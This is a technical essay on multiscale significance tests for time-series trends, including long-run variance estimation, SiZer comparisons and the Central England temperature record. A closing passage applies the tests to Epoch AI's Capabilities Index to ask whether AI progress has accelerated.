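The model is the familiar smooth trend plus stationary errors. Khismatullina and Vogt smooth with the Epanechnikov kernel, which is proportional to $1-x^2$, where $x$ is the distance from the middle of the window divided by the bandwidth. The kernel reaches zero at $x=\pm1$, so each window extends one bandwidth on either side of its midpoint. They place midpoints five years apart and use bandwidths of 3, 8, 13 and so on up to 88 years. The smallest windows give weight to 5 yearly temperatures and the largest to 175.

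For each window they calculate

$$\hat\psi = \sum_t w_tY_t, \qquad w_t \propto (1-x_t^2)\,x_t, \qquad \sum_t w_t^2=1$$

where the middle expression holds for windows that lie wholly inside the data. Apart from its scale, $\hat\psi$ is the slope of a local line, as in SiZer. Because the squared weights sum to one, independent errors would give $\hat\psi$ the same variance in every window, namely the variance of a single error. With dependent errors, its variance approaches the long-run variance $J$ as the window grows. Dividing by $\sqrt{\hat J}$, the estimated long-run standard deviation, therefore puts all the windows on roughly the same scale.

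### Keeping small windows from dominating

Having the same variance is not enough, because there are many more small windows than large ones. Let $h$ now be the bandwidth as a fraction of the whole series. About $1/(2h)$ windows fit side by side, which comes to 60 for the smallest windows here and 2 for the largest. On pure noise, the largest of $1/(2h)$ independent standard normal values is roughly

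$$\lambda(h)=\sqrt{2\log\frac{1}{2h}}$$

when $h$ is small. The most extreme statistic in a flat series would therefore usually come from a small window. A single cut-off would have to be high enough for those, which would make it needlessly strict for the large windows. Following the statisticians Dümbgen and Spokoiny, Khismatullina and Vogt subtract $\lambda(h)$ first and then take the maximum:

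$$\hat\Psi=\max_{\text{all windows}}\left\{\frac{|\hat\psi|}{\sqrt{\hat J}}-\lambda(h)\right\}$$

The critical value $q$ comes from simulation. The analyst draws 359 independent standard normal values, applies the same windows and weights, subtracts $\lambda(h)$ and records the maximum. After many repetitions, $q$ is the number that 5% of these maxima exceed. A window in the real data is significant if $|\hat\psi|/\sqrt{\hat J}$ exceeds $q+\lambda(h)$.

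The test can use independent normal noise to judge dependent temperatures because, over a long enough window, sums of weakly dependent errors behave like sums of independent normal values with variance $J$. All the dependence enters through $\hat J$, so $q$ depends only on the length of the series and the choice of windows.

An R package implements the test. In the package's guide, *Multiscale Inference for Nonparametric Time Trends*, Khismatullina and Vogt recommend 5,000 repetitions. The sample code for the temperature data uses 10 in one place and 100 in another, presumably to save time. Anyone who copies the code will need to raise those numbers, because 10 repetitions give only a very rough estimate of the 5% point.

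### Estimating the long-run variance from differences

The test is only as good as $\hat J$. Like Park, Hannig and Kang, Khismatullina and Vogt avoid a pilot bandwidth by working with differences, in their case between values $k$ years apart:

$$Y_t-Y_{t-k} = (\varepsilon_t-\varepsilon_{t-k}) + \text{change in trend over } k \text{ years}$$

The last term is close to zero if the trend is smooth and $k$ is small compared with the length of the series.

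Suppose the errors are AR(1) with coefficient $\phi$ and fresh noise of variance $\sigma_e^2$. Write $g_k(0)$ for the variance of the $k$-year differences and $g_k(1)$ for the covariance between neighbouring ones. A short calculation gives

$$g_k(1)=\phi\,g_k(0)-\sigma_e^2\phi^{k-1}$$

For large $k$ the last term vanishes, and $\phi$ is the ratio $g_k(1)/g_k(0)$. Khismatullina and Vogt use this ratio with $k=25$ as a first estimate. $k$ has to be large enough for a shock to fade but small enough for the trend to cancel.

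Taking differences over 25 steps does not fully remove a strong trend, and the remaining trend makes the errors look more persistent than they are. If the trend rises by $b$ per step, every difference over $k$ steps contains an extra $bk$. This adds $b^2k^2$ to both $g_k(0)$ and $g_k(1)$ when they are calculated as average products, which pulls their ratio towards 1. In one of the researchers' simulations, the true $\phi$ is 0.25 and the trend rises by ten error standard deviations over 500 values, or half a standard deviation over 25 steps. This adds 0.25 times the error variance to both quantities, so their ratio rises from 0.5/2, or 0.25, to 0.75/2.25, or 0.33. The resulting estimate of the long-run variance is about 38% too high.

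The second stage reduces this bias by using differences only 1 to 10 steps apart, over which even a steep trend changes little. The term $\sigma_e^2\phi^{k-1}$ is no longer negligible at these distances, so the researchers calculate it from the first estimate and add it back. They average the ten resulting values of $\phi$ and obtain $\hat J=\hat\sigma_e^2/(1-\hat\phi)^2$. With more autoregressive terms, the sum of the coefficients replaces $\hat\phi$.

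In the simulation with the steep trend, the final estimates of $\phi$ centre on about 0.25, while an older difference-based method by Hall and Van Keilegom clearly overestimates it. An overestimate of $J$ is at least conservative, since it makes rises harder to find.

Other work supports differencing when the trend is not smooth. *Difference-based covariance matrix estimate in time series nonparametric regression* (2023) reports simulations of series with four abrupt changes. Estimates of the long-run variance had a mean squared error of 974 when computed from regression residuals and 276 when computed from differences.

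Differencing can also estimate $J$ without an autoregressive model. *Fast and Optimal Inference for Change Points in Piecewise Polynomials via Differencing* (2023) sums the values in consecutive blocks and takes differences of the totals. Second differences cancel a straight line exactly, and the average of their squares, divided by six times the block length, estimates $J$. The blocks have to be long compared with the range of the dependence, which a short series may not allow. Khismatullina and Vogt prefer an autoregressive model, even though it may be slightly wrong, because estimates without one tend to be imprecise and sensitive to tuning. The journal version of their paper, *Multiscale inference and long-run variance estimation in non-parametric regression* (2020), extends the estimator to autoregressions with infinitely many terms.

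### Four intervals of increase

For the temperature series, the Bayesian information criterion, which weighs a model's fit against its number of parameters, selects an AR(2) model:

$$\varepsilon_t = 0.167\,\varepsilon_{t-1}+0.178\,\varepsilon_{t-2}+e_t, \qquad \hat J=0.749$$

These values imply that a single year's error has a variance of about 0.35, or a standard deviation of 0.59 °C. The dependence between years is fairly mild. The long-run variance is 2.2 times the single-year variance, so an average over the 359 years is about as precise as one over 166 independent years.

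At the 5% level, Khismatullina and Vogt find increases in four intervals: 1686 to 1742, 1831 to 2007, 1866 to 2012, and 1871 to 2017. They find no decrease.

These intervals are minimal, which means that no smaller significant window lies inside them. Many larger windows are also significant, but listing them would add nothing, because any window that contains 1686 to 1742 also contains the rise within those years. The last three intervals overlap from 1871 to 2007, so one period of warming within those years would account for all three. The results therefore establish at least two rises, one early and one late.

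The intervals are long because yearly temperatures are noisy. The formulas above give these values for some of the windows:

| Bandwidth in years | Temperatures used | $\lambda(h)$ | Standard error of slope, °C per century |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 5 | 2.86 | 28 |
| 13 | 25 | 2.29 | 2.7 |
| 28 | 55 | 1.93 | 0.86 |
| 73 | 145 | 1.34 | 0.20 |
| 88 | 175 | 1.19 | 0.15 |

To be significant, a slope must be more than $q+\lambda(h)$ times its standard error. Even without $q$, a slope in a window of 25 temperatures would have to exceed 6 °C per century, so an estimated warming of 1 °C in 25 years would not be significant. Finding no significant decrease is therefore weak evidence against short cold spells, but stronger evidence against a long decline.

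The test is also stricter than necessary in the smallest windows. It divides by the long-run standard deviation in every window, but slowly varying errors affect both halves of a short window alike and partly cancel in the slope. Under the fitted AR(2) model, the variance of $\hat\psi$ in a window of 5 temperatures is about 0.35, less than half of the 0.749 used in the test. Dependent SiZer avoids this problem by calculating the variance separately for each window.

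### What the 95% refers to

With a probability of about 95%, the trend rises somewhere in every reported interval, though not necessarily throughout any of them. The package guide describes the trend as increasing "on each of these intervals", which is easy to misread as a steady climb from 1871 to 2017.

The proof splits each $\hat\psi$ into a trend part, which is its expected value, and a noise part. With a probability of about 95%, the noise parts stay within $\pm(q+\lambda(h))\sqrt{\hat J}$ in all the windows at once. When that happens, any $\hat\psi$ above the upper limit must have a positive trend part. For a window inside the data, the trend part is a weighted sum of slopes between the midpoint and the other years. None of the weights is negative, so the sum can be positive only if the trend rises somewhere in the window.

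The argument supports a slightly stronger claim than the published one. The weighted sum has to be positive, so a brief rise in the middle of a long decline would not qualify. But either a steady rise over the whole period or a flat trend until 1970 followed by a steep rise could produce the interval from 1871 to 2017.

The 95% covers random errors around the trend, but not changes in how people measured temperature. One such change, in 1722, falls inside the interval from 1686 to 1742. Shi, Beaulieu and colleagues (2021), in *Changepoint Detection*, explain that the instrumental records before 1722 do not overlap, so the compilers used weather diaries and a series from Utrecht to adjust the record and fill gaps. From 1722 to 1760, most readings came from unheated rooms, and the compilers converted them to outdoor temperatures using a few outdoor measurements. If the conversion is off by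 a few tenths of a degree, part of the early rise is an artefact, and the test would still count it as trend. Some researchers use only the data from 1772 onwards for this reason. The data for the later intervals are much better.

### The most recent years

A window whose midpoint is less than one bandwidth from the end of the series extends beyond the data. Khismatullina and Vogt include such windows in the test, but a significant result there only means that the trend is not constant, so they leave these windows out of the lists of increases and decreases.

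Their proof measures all slopes from the midpoint, which causes a problem near the end of the series. In a window with data on both sides, every slope has a non-negative weight. Near the end, the local line has to be balanced around a point earlier than the midpoint, and some weights become negative. The proof then does not rule out a falling trend producing a positive trend part.

The remaining windows lie inside the data and make little use of the latest observations. The interval from 1871 to 2017 is an extreme case. Its midpoint is in the 1940s, and the comparison gives most weight to the years around 1901 and 1985. The last ten years with any weight, 2006 to 2015, have about 7% of the weight in the later half. The temperatures for 2016 and 2017 have no weight because midpoints are five years apart and the kernel is zero at the edges. Such windows are of very little use for judging whether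 a series has risen in recent months.

The restriction looks stricter than it needs to be, however. A local least-squares slope can also be written in terms of pairs of observations:

$$\hat\beta_1=\frac{\sum_{s<t}K_sK_t\,(t-s)(Y_t-Y_s)}{\sum_{s<t}K_sK_t\,(t-s)^2}$$

where $K_t$ is the kernel weight of year $t$. This is a weighted average of the slopes between all pairs of years in the window. No weight is negative, even if half of the window is empty, so the expected slope can only be positive if the trend rises somewhere in the part with data. The simulated critical value already covers these windows. A statement of sign should therefore be possible right up to the last observation, although the published theorem does not include it.

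Even then, trends are hardest to detect at the end of a series, because the slope's standard error at the last date is about 2.8 times as large as in the middle for the same bandwidth.

### What the test has to assume

The guarantee requires a smooth trend and stationary errors whose dependence fades fast enough. The condition on dependence excludes errors with long memory and the cosine with a random phase. The errors also need slightly more than four finite moments, which rules out very heavy tails.

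These assumptions only partly solve the problem of separating trend from dependence. In the theory, the trend stretches to fill longer and longer series, while a shock to the errors still fades after the same number of years, so the two are easy to tell apart in the limit. But a real series has a fixed length. AR(1) errors with $\phi=0.99$ satisfy all the conditions, yet their autocorrelation takes about 298 years to fall to 0.05, and the record covers 359 years.

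Like the method of Park, Hannig and Kang, the variance estimator treats slow movements mostly as trend. A swing that lasts a century hardly changes over 10 years, so $\hat J$ leaves it out and the test may count it as a rise, even if very persistent errors produced it. The trend in the Central England series could therefore include slow natural variation as well as any effect of human activity, and the test does not separate the two.

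Shi and colleagues separate trend from error differently in the same series, extended to 2020. They model the trend as straight lines that can change abruptly in level and slope, and they compare models by fit, with a penalty for complexity. Their preferred model has a change to faster warming in the late 1980s and independent errors. They consider such shifts more plausible than short or long memory. The mild dependence in the AR(2) model may therefore partly reflect trend changes too abrupt for a smooth curve, or the shifts may partly reflect dependence.

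Both analyses find recent warming, which is reassuring given how differently they treat the errors. The changepoint model dates the warming to the late 1980s, while the multiscale test only places a rise somewhere within a 146-year period. The more precise date depends on the assumption that the trend is made of straight lines. Shi and colleagues also find no significant change in the variability of the series, which supports the assumption of stationary errors.

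### Later versions of the test

Khismatullina and Vogt have since extended the method to several series in *Multiscale Comparison of Nonparametric Trend Curves* (2022). For each window, they test whether two series have the same trend there. The test identifies which pairs differ and in which intervals, again with one error rate for all the comparisons. Vaughan's map for comparing two series has a similar purpose.

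The version for counts, in *Nonparametric comparison of epidemic time trends* (2020), compares COVID-19 cases across countries. Counts vary more when they are larger, so the model lets the variance be a multiple $\sigma^2$ of the expected count. This multiple is the overdispersion, and it would be 1 if cases were independent random events. For a series of daily counts $X_t$, the estimate is

$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac{\sum_{t=2}^{n}(X_t-X_{t-1})^2}{2\sum_{t=1}^{n}X_t}$$

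The package guide applies the method to 137 days of data from five European countries, using windows of one to four weeks. The variance formula uses differences between neighbouring days, which cancel most of the trend but also much of any positive dependence between those days. If high counts come in runs for reasons other than the trend, the formula underestimates the variance and the test finds too many differences.

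In *Multiscale Comparison of Nonparametric Trending Coefficients*, Khismatullina and van der Sluis (2025) compare how strongly different series respond to a common influence over time. As an example, they examine the effects of US monetary shocks on the United States and 49 other economies, and find that the effects differ.

The most serious criticism is that, if windows can be arbitrarily small, subtracting the correction $\lambda(h)$ is safe only for normally distributed noise. Köhne and Mies (2025) prove this in *At the edge of Donsker's Theorem*. They construct noise that is zero part of the time and normal otherwise, for which the corrected maximum grows without limit even though there is no signal. Khismatullina and Vogt avoid this by requiring a minimum window size, but the size needed depends on the tails and dependence of the errors, which are unknown in practice.

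Köhne and Mies instead divide each statistic by $\sqrt{\log(e/2h)}$. The result remains valid for a wide class of noise with tails that are not too heavy, if the significance level is small enough. They combine it with a bootstrap, which resamples the noise to find critical values, to allow for errors whose behaviour changes over time. The problem is probably minor for the temperature series, because yearly averages are close to normal and the shortest reported interval uses 55 of them.

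Testing for acceleration requires weights that estimate the second derivative. Khismatullina and Vogt note that the theory allows this, but their package tests only levels and slopes.

A statistically significant rise can also be too small to matter, since almost any slope becomes detectable in a long enough series. *Multiscale detection of practically significant changes in a gradually varying time series* (2025) therefore tests for differences larger than a threshold the analyst chooses in advance, such as half a degree. The test compares the average over an initial period with the average over every later window.

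## Simulated series: how often the maps are wrong

In a simulated series the researcher chooses the trend, so they can count the mistakes on a map. The error rate depends heavily on whether one counts points or whole maps. In one experiment with mild dependence, fewer than 3% of the points on an average map are wrong. In another, about two maps in five show a false rise or fall somewhere.

### The share of wrong points

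Rondonotti and colleagues simulated series of 400 values around the trend

$$m(i)=\sin\left(\frac{6\pi i}{400}\right)-\frac{i}{400}$$

which has three full waves and a gentle overall fall. They added three kinds of noise and simulated 100 series with each. The first kind is white noise, which consists of independent values. In the second, neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.50 and errors further apart have none. The third is fractional Gaussian noise, which has long memory.

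For each series they drew the usual four maps, from nearly independent to strongly dependent errors, and compared every point with a map of the trend without noise. They ignored grey points. A point counts as an error if it has the wrong colour, or any colour where the true map has none. It counts as a miss if it is purple where the trend really rises or falls. The error rate is the share of errors among all usable points, and power is one minus the share of misses. The averages were:

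| Pilot bandwidth | White noise: error | power | Short memory: error | power | Long memory: error | power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest | 1.6% | 76% | 2.6% | 70% | 33% | 62% |
| Second | 0.01% | 56% | 0.9% | 62% | 27% | 51% |
| Third | 0% | 50% | 0.08% | 51% | 23% | 42% |
| Largest | 0% | 47% | 0.01% | 44% | 16% | 29% |

With white noise or short memory, the worst single map had 4.6% of its points wrong. The trend makes a low error rate easy to achieve because its slope is zero at only six moments, which leaves very few places where a map could mark a rise on a flat trend. Most mistakes would have to be rises marked as falls, or the reverse.

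The loss of power is more informative. With white noise, power drops from 76% to 47% as the pilot bandwidth grows, even though the noise has no dependence. A wide pilot smoother counts part of the waves as dependence, which widens the intervals. The small bandwidths also turn grey, so the remaining points are mostly at large bandwidths, where smoothing has flattened the waves.

Under this definition, even a point with the wrong colour counts towards power, because only a purple point can be a miss. The share of points that are right is therefore the power minus the error rate. With long memory, that share is 29%, 23%, 19% and 13% for the four pilot bandwidths, which is lower than the error rate in all four cases.

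### Why long memory defeats the method

In fractional Gaussian noise the correlation between errors $k$ steps apart is

$$\rho(k)=\tfrac12\left(|k+1|^{2H}-2|k|^{2H}+|k-1|^{2H}\right)$$

where the Hurst exponent $H$ is 0.5 for independent errors and approaches 1 as the memory gets longer. Rondonotti and colleagues used $H=0.9$. The correlation is then 0.74 between neighbours and still 0.29 between errors 100 steps apart. For comparison, AR(1) errors with the same correlation between neighbours would be practically unrelated after 20 steps.

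The variance of an average of $n$ values is $\sigma^2n^{2H-2}$, so the equivalent number of independent values is

$$n^\star=n^{2-2H}=n^{0.2}$$

For 400 values that comes to 3.3. It would take 3,125 values to reach 5, and 100,000 to reach 10.

The adjusted effective sample size can never exceed $n^\star$, so with the right value of 3.3 it would be below the minimum of 5 everywhere and the whole map would be grey. The false colours appeared because the method greatly overestimated $n^\star$. It estimates $n^\star$ from the spread of 20 group means as if they were independent, but with this noise neighbouring group means are also correlated, at 0.74. Even applied to the errors themselves, the formula would typically give an $n^\star$ of around 50.

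The experiment exaggerates the problem somewhat. The long-memory noise also has 20 times the variance of the other two kinds, so the waves are almost invisible and the colour of a point is nearly random. Smaller noise would probably have produced fewer wrong colours, but not for a flat trend, because the intervals shrink along with the noise.

The share of wrong points also varied widely around these averages. At the largest pilot bandwidth, half of the long-memory maps had at most 4% of their points wrong, but the worst had 62%. Someone with a single series cannot tell how much of its map is wrong.

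### Any false colour at all

People usually want to know whether a series has risen, and one false patch of colour is enough to mislead them, so the relevant error rate is the share of maps with any false colour. Hannig and Marron measured this rate for the original SiZer by drawing 1,000 maps of pure white noise, each from 1,600 values. False colour appeared on 595 of the maps, or 59.5%.

They sorted the maps by the number of coloured points. A map has 11 rows of about 400 points, or 4,400 in all:

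| Position among the 1,000 maps | Falsely coloured points | Share of the map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500th | 2 | 0.05% |
| 750th | 30 | 0.7% |
| 850th | 88 | 2% |
| 950th | 573 | 13% |

Of the 1,000 maps, 60% contain at least one false finding, although the typical map has almost no wrong points.

Hannig and Marron say that experienced users had learned not to trust very small patches. That caution is enough for maps like the 500th, whose two false points are in the bottom row. Larger false patches are harder to dismiss. They tend to occur at large bandwidths, near the top of the map, where neighbouring windows share nearly all their data, so a single unlucky stretch of noise can colour a wide area.

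### Better multipliers

The block formula for the multiplier $q(h)$ causes much of the error because it underestimates how many chances a row has to go wrong. Hannig and Marron replaced it with a result from extreme value theory, the study of how large the maximum of many random values is likely to be.

If a row had $g$ independent test statistics, the chance that all of them stay below $x$ would be $\Phi(x)^g$. The statistics in a row are correlated, so the effective number is smaller. They write it as $\theta g$, with

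$$\theta=2\Phi\left(\sqrt{3\log g}\;\frac{\Delta}{2h}\right)-1$$

where $\Delta$ is the distance between neighbouring points on the map. The new multiplier is

$$q(h)=\Phi^{-1}\left(\left(1-\frac{\alpha}{2}\right)^{1/(\theta g)}\right)$$

In the earlier example, with 100 observations, a bandwidth of 4 and one map point per observation, $\theta$ is 0.36, so the row has about 36 effective tests, whereas the block formula gives 10. Using 36 instead of 10 raises the multiplier from 2.80 to 3.19. With a multiplier of 2.80, a row of pure noise would show a false colour about 17% of the time instead of 5%.

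This still controls the error separately for each row. To control it for the whole map, Hannig and Marron add up $\theta g$ over all the rows, calculate a single multiplier from the total, and use it in every row. For the maps of 1,600 values, the total is 886 and the multiplier is about 4.0.

On the same 1,000 noise series, the row-by-row version left between 15% and 25% of maps with some false colour, down from 60%. The whole-map version came close to its 5% target in simulated regressions with 1,600 or 6,400 values. With 100 or 400 values, the maps are still unreliable at small bandwidths, where a window may hold too few points to estimate the noise level reliably. The normal distribution then understates the uncertainty. Hannig and Marron tried the t distribution, the standard remedy, but it made the maps too conservative to be useful.

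The whole-map version can also miss real features. In a test curve with 11 jumps, the original SiZer found all 11 plus one false jump. The row-by-row version also found all 11, with a smaller false patch. The whole-map version removed the false jump but missed a real one. In data on British family incomes from 1975, it also missed the dip between two peaks that an independent analysis had confirmed. Hannig and Marron therefore recommend the row-by-row version by default, and the whole-map version when the stakes are high, such as before committing a lot of research effort to explaining a feature.

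Park and colleagues extended the row-by-row multiplier to dependent errors by replacing the 3 in the formula for $\theta$ with a quantity that depends on the autocovariances. When the dependence is short compared with the bandwidth, this hardly changes the multiplier, so almost all of the correction for dependence belongs in the standard error. With 100 observations and a bandwidth of 10, the multiplier is about 2.9 whether the AR(1) coefficient is 0 or 0.5, while the block formula gives 2.49 for a coefficient of 0 and 2.85 for 0.5. Positive dependence makes neighbouring slopes slightly more alike, so if anything there are fewer separate chances of a false colour.

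They illustrate the repairs on 100 values of short-memory noise with no trend. The new multiplier removes many, but not all, of the false patches from the four maps. When they also estimate the autocovariances from differences, they get a single map with no false colour. This is only one simulated series, so it doesn't measure an error rate.

### Two methods on the same flat series

Khismatullina and Vogt provide the missing error rates. They compared their multiscale test with time-series SiZer as Park and colleagues describe it, after finding that the 2007 version did worse. They gave both methods the true autocovariances, which removes the hardest part of the problem, and counted a SiZer map as a false alarm if it had any colour. With an AR(1) coefficient of 0.25 and a nominal level of 5%, the results for 1,000 flat series of each length were:

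| Length of series | SiZer: some false rise or fall | Multiscale test: some false rise or fall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 250 | 34.7% | 3.4% |
| 350 | 39.9% | 4.6% |
| 500 | 45.2% | 3.9% |

SiZer gives false alarms more often as the series gets longer because the researchers used more bandwidths for longer series. After the rule on effective sample size is applied, about 12 bandwidths, one per row of the map, are left for 250 values and 25 for 500. If the rows were independent and each had a 5% error rate, 46% of maps for 250 values and 72% for 500 would contain a false alarm. The actual rates are lower because the rows overlap, but adding rows still raises the chance of a false alarm.

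SiZer also found real trends more often, but a method that raises the alarm a third of the time on flat series is bound to. A fairer comparison is to choose nominal levels at which the two methods have similar actual error rates. The published results allow this for 250 values and a straight line that rises by 2, or about two standard deviations of the errors:

| Method | Nominal level | False alarms when flat | Detections when rising |
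| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SiZer | 5% | 34.7% | 94.7% |
| SiZer | 1% | 10.6% | 71.7% |
| Multiscale test | 10% | 9.2% | 82.9% |
| Multiscale test | 5% | 3.4% | 65.3% |

When both tests have a false alarm rate of about one in ten, the multiscale test finds the rise more often. The same holds with a coefficient of −0.25. A linear trend may suit the multiscale test particularly well because its threshold is lowest in the largest windows, where such a trend is easiest to see.

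Another simulated trend was flat except for one bump in the middle fifth of the series. Both methods usually found the bump. SiZer more often marked rises and falls outside it, while the multiscale test sometimes reported an interval much wider than the bump.

Khismatullina and Vogt regard SiZer and their own test as complementary, with SiZer for exploring a series and their test for making claims with a stated error rate. That seems right, and it is close to Hannig and Marron's advice about the two kinds of multiplier. The package page, RDocumentation's *MSinference* (2024), lists a function that draws a SiZer map from the results of the multiscale test, so one picture can combine the two.

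### How large a rise has to be

In a separate set of simulations, Khismatullina and Vogt estimated the dependence from each series, as an analyst would have to. The trend was flat for the first half of each series and then rose in a straight line. With 250 values and an AR(1) coefficient of 0.5, the shallowest rise they tried was 0.75 over the last 125 values, or about two-thirds of the errors' standard deviation. The test detected something in only 9.7% of these series, compared with 4.2% of flat series with the same errors.

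Power varies a great deal between their settings, from under 10% to 100%. Nearly all of this variation disappears if one divides the total rise by $\sqrt J$, the long-run standard deviation of the errors:

| Rise divided by $\sqrt J$ | 250 values | 350 values | 500 values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.38 | 10% | 14% | 16% |
| 0.50 | 14% | 23% | 31% |
| 0.63 | 22% | 36% | 47% |
| 0.75 | 34% | 48% | 72% |
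| 0.94 | 55% | 75% | 92% |
| 1.25 | 85% | 97% | 99.7% |

The ratio of 0.94 occurs twice in the simulations, once for a rise of 0.75 with a coefficient of −0.25 and once for a rise of 1.25 with a coefficient of 0.25. With 250 values, the test succeeded in 54.8% of series in the first case and 54.3% in the second. Dependence therefore reduces power mainly by raising $J$.

Power also stays about the same if the ratio shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, which gives a rough idea of what to expect from shorter series. With 250 values, 80% power requires a rise of about 1.2 times $\sqrt J$. With 50 values, it would require about 2.7 times $\sqrt J$. For a coefficient of 0.5, that is more than four and a half standard deviations of the errors, all within the last 25 values. Even that is probably optimistic, because 50 values are too few to estimate $J$ well.

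Trends are much easier to detect in a series like the Central England record. With 350 values and errors like those fitted to the temperatures, the test detected a rise of 0.75 °C in 65% of simulated series and a rise of 1 °C in 92%.

### Steep trends and persistent errors

Khismatullina and Vogt also tested their variance estimator on series of 500 values with eight AR(1) coefficients from −0.95 to 0.95. The trend rose by either one or ten standard deviations of the errors. They compared their estimator with the older one by Hall and Van Keilegom, and with an ideal estimator computed directly from the errors.

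With the moderate trend, the two practical estimators are about equally accurate except at coefficients of −0.75 and −0.95, where the older one often gives values below −1, which are impossible for a stationary AR(1) process. With the steep trend, the newer estimator is clearly more accurate for most coefficients. Its advantage largely disappears when the coefficient is close to 1, because the older estimate cannot exceed 1 and so cannot be much too high.

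Strongly persistent errors are also a problem for the newer estimator. Its first stage assumes that a shock has faded after 25 steps. This is reasonable for coefficients up to 0.75, but with a coefficient of 0.95, 29% of a shock is left after 24 steps. For a series with this coefficient and no trend, the estimator's formulas give a first-stage coefficient of about 0.93, even if the series is very long, and the second stage barely changes it. Because $J$ depends on the square of $1/(1-\phi)$, this small error makes the estimate of $J$ only a little over half of the true value. In the largest windows, the test statistics could be up to a third too large.

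The simulations of flat series don't show how many false alarms this would cause, because they stop at a coefficient of 0.5.

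## The Epoch Capabilities Index: has progress sped up?

The simulated series have at least 250 values, but the Epoch Capabilities Index, which places AI models on a single scale of general ability, has far fewer. In the September 2026 data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, only 18 models from GPT-4 onwards scored higher than every earlier model. The best score has clearly risen, but it is still an open question whether it is now rising faster than before and, if so, since when.

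### One score from many benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks. No single benchmark can follow progress for long, because early models all score near 0% and later ones all score near 100%. Epoch therefore fits all the models and benchmarks together. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

$$\mu_{m,b}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

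Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, which is its index value, and $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope $\alpha_b$ determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The method comes from educational testing, where it is used to compare students who sat different exams.

WeirdML, a coding test, and ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles, have the same difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an index value of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI.

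Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks, which now give scores for 264 models. Epoch uses each model's best result across settings such as thinking effort, and adjusts for random guessing and known errors in the questions.

The index's scale is arbitrary, because Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scores every other model relative to those two. A slope in points per year therefore means nothing by itself, but Epoch treats a change in slope as a sign of faster or slower progress.

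Even whether the trend's slope changes depends on the formula that sets the index's scale. If scores rise by 14 points a year, a model's odds of success on a benchmark with a slope of 0.08 triple every year. The logarithm of the odds then rises in a straight line, the odds accelerate, and the success rate eventually flattens out. Progress appears as a rise on all three scales but not as an acceleration on all three, so a claim that progress has sped up is always about progress on a particular scale. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* similarly objects that modelling assumptions determine the intervals on the index.

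### Why the errors move together

Models are tested on many of the same benchmarks, so if the fit underestimates a benchmark's difficulty, every model tested on it gets too low a score. The first version of FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, had errors in 43% of the problems in its easier tiers. Epoch corrects for these errors, but any mistake in the correction affects every model tested on FrontierMath.

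The scores are also linked because they are fitted jointly, so new results change old scores. In the data Epoch used for an analysis of models up to December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.99 and GPT-5.2 scored 152.03. In the September 2026 table, they score 153.06 and 153.31, which puts GPT-5.2 ahead. An error in the estimated gap between the two anchors also stretches or squeezes all the other scores together.

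Related models tend to share strengths, too. OpenAI made 10 of the 13 record-setting reasoning models in the September table. If its models are unusually good at coding, their scores will be unusually high on several benchmarks at once, but the index formula treats these deviations as independent noise.

Much of the error in the scores appears to be shared across models. The scores of the nine record-setting non-reasoning models after GPT-4 scatter around a straight line by only about half a point, but their published 90% intervals correspond to errors of about two points each. Independent errors of that size would produce much more scatter, even though choosing only record-setters removes some of it.

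This is a problem for a significance map. An error that shifts or tilts the whole line doesn't change the residuals, so a standard error calculated from them misses it. Epoch AI handles this better by refitting the index to 500 resampled datasets and drawing a new trend line each time.

### A frontier can only rise

Epoch's trends use a frontier series, which includes only models that scored higher than every earlier model when released. Each score in the series is therefore higher than the last. Local slopes are averages of the slopes between pairs of points, so every slope on the map is positive and no part of the map can be red at any bandwidth.

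Pure noise would also give a rising frontier. Suppose that 200 models have independent scores from one normal distribution. The $i$th model is the best so far with probability $1/i$, so the expected number of frontier points is

$$1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1{200}\approx5.9$$

About six points would therefore appear in strictly rising order. Six points in random order would do this only once in 720 times, so an ordinary trend test would usually report a rise. But the order is fixed, so a blue map of the frontier's level is not evidence of a trend.

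This rise is clear without the map, though. The frontier went up by 36 points between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5. If 200 scores were pure noise with errors of two points, the best would typically be only about 5.5 points above the average.

The artefact is a bigger problem when measuring changes in speed. If models are released at a steady rate, a frontier produced by noise alone flattens out because records become rarer. It rises faster again if releases become more frequent. The best of 20 equally good models scores on average about 0.7 standard deviations higher than the best of 5, so an increase in releases can look like faster progress.

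Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checks for this by preparing the data in four ways. One uses the main numbered releases of three developers whether or not they set a record, and another interpolates between records to get daily values. The broad conclusions hold in all four.

### Mapping curvature instead of slope

An acceleration is a positive second derivative. Chaudhuri and Marron (2002), in *Curvature vs. Slope Inference for Features in Nonparametric Curve Estimates*, developed the map for this, now known as SiCon. At each date $t_0$ and bandwidth $h$, the analyst fits a curve instead of a line, choosing $a$, $b$ and $c$ to minimise

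$$\sum_i\left[Y_i-a-b(t_i-t_0)-\frac c2(t_i-t_0)^2\right]^2K_h(t_i-t_0)$$

The fitted $c$ is the second derivative. The point is orange if $c$ is significantly positive, cyan if significantly negative, and green otherwise.

One of their simulated examples has the same problem as the AI frontier. It has 200 noisy values around a wave on a steep upward line. The ordinary SiZer map is only blue and purple because the steady rise masks the wave, but the second-derivative map shows every arch.

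The colours can also help to distinguish two kinds of speed-up, and Epoch's two accounts of the index differ on which one occurred. If the slope increases and stays higher, the map should show orange with no cyan after it. If the level jumps once and the old slope resumes, the smoothed slope rises and then falls back, which gives orange followed by cyan.

### A break in April 2024

The first account, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, fits two straight lines that meet at a break to data from 17 frontier models from December 2021 to November 2025. It tries 5,000 break dates and keeps the one with the smallest sum of squared residuals, 8 April 2024. The slope is 8.3 points a year before the break and 15.5 after it.

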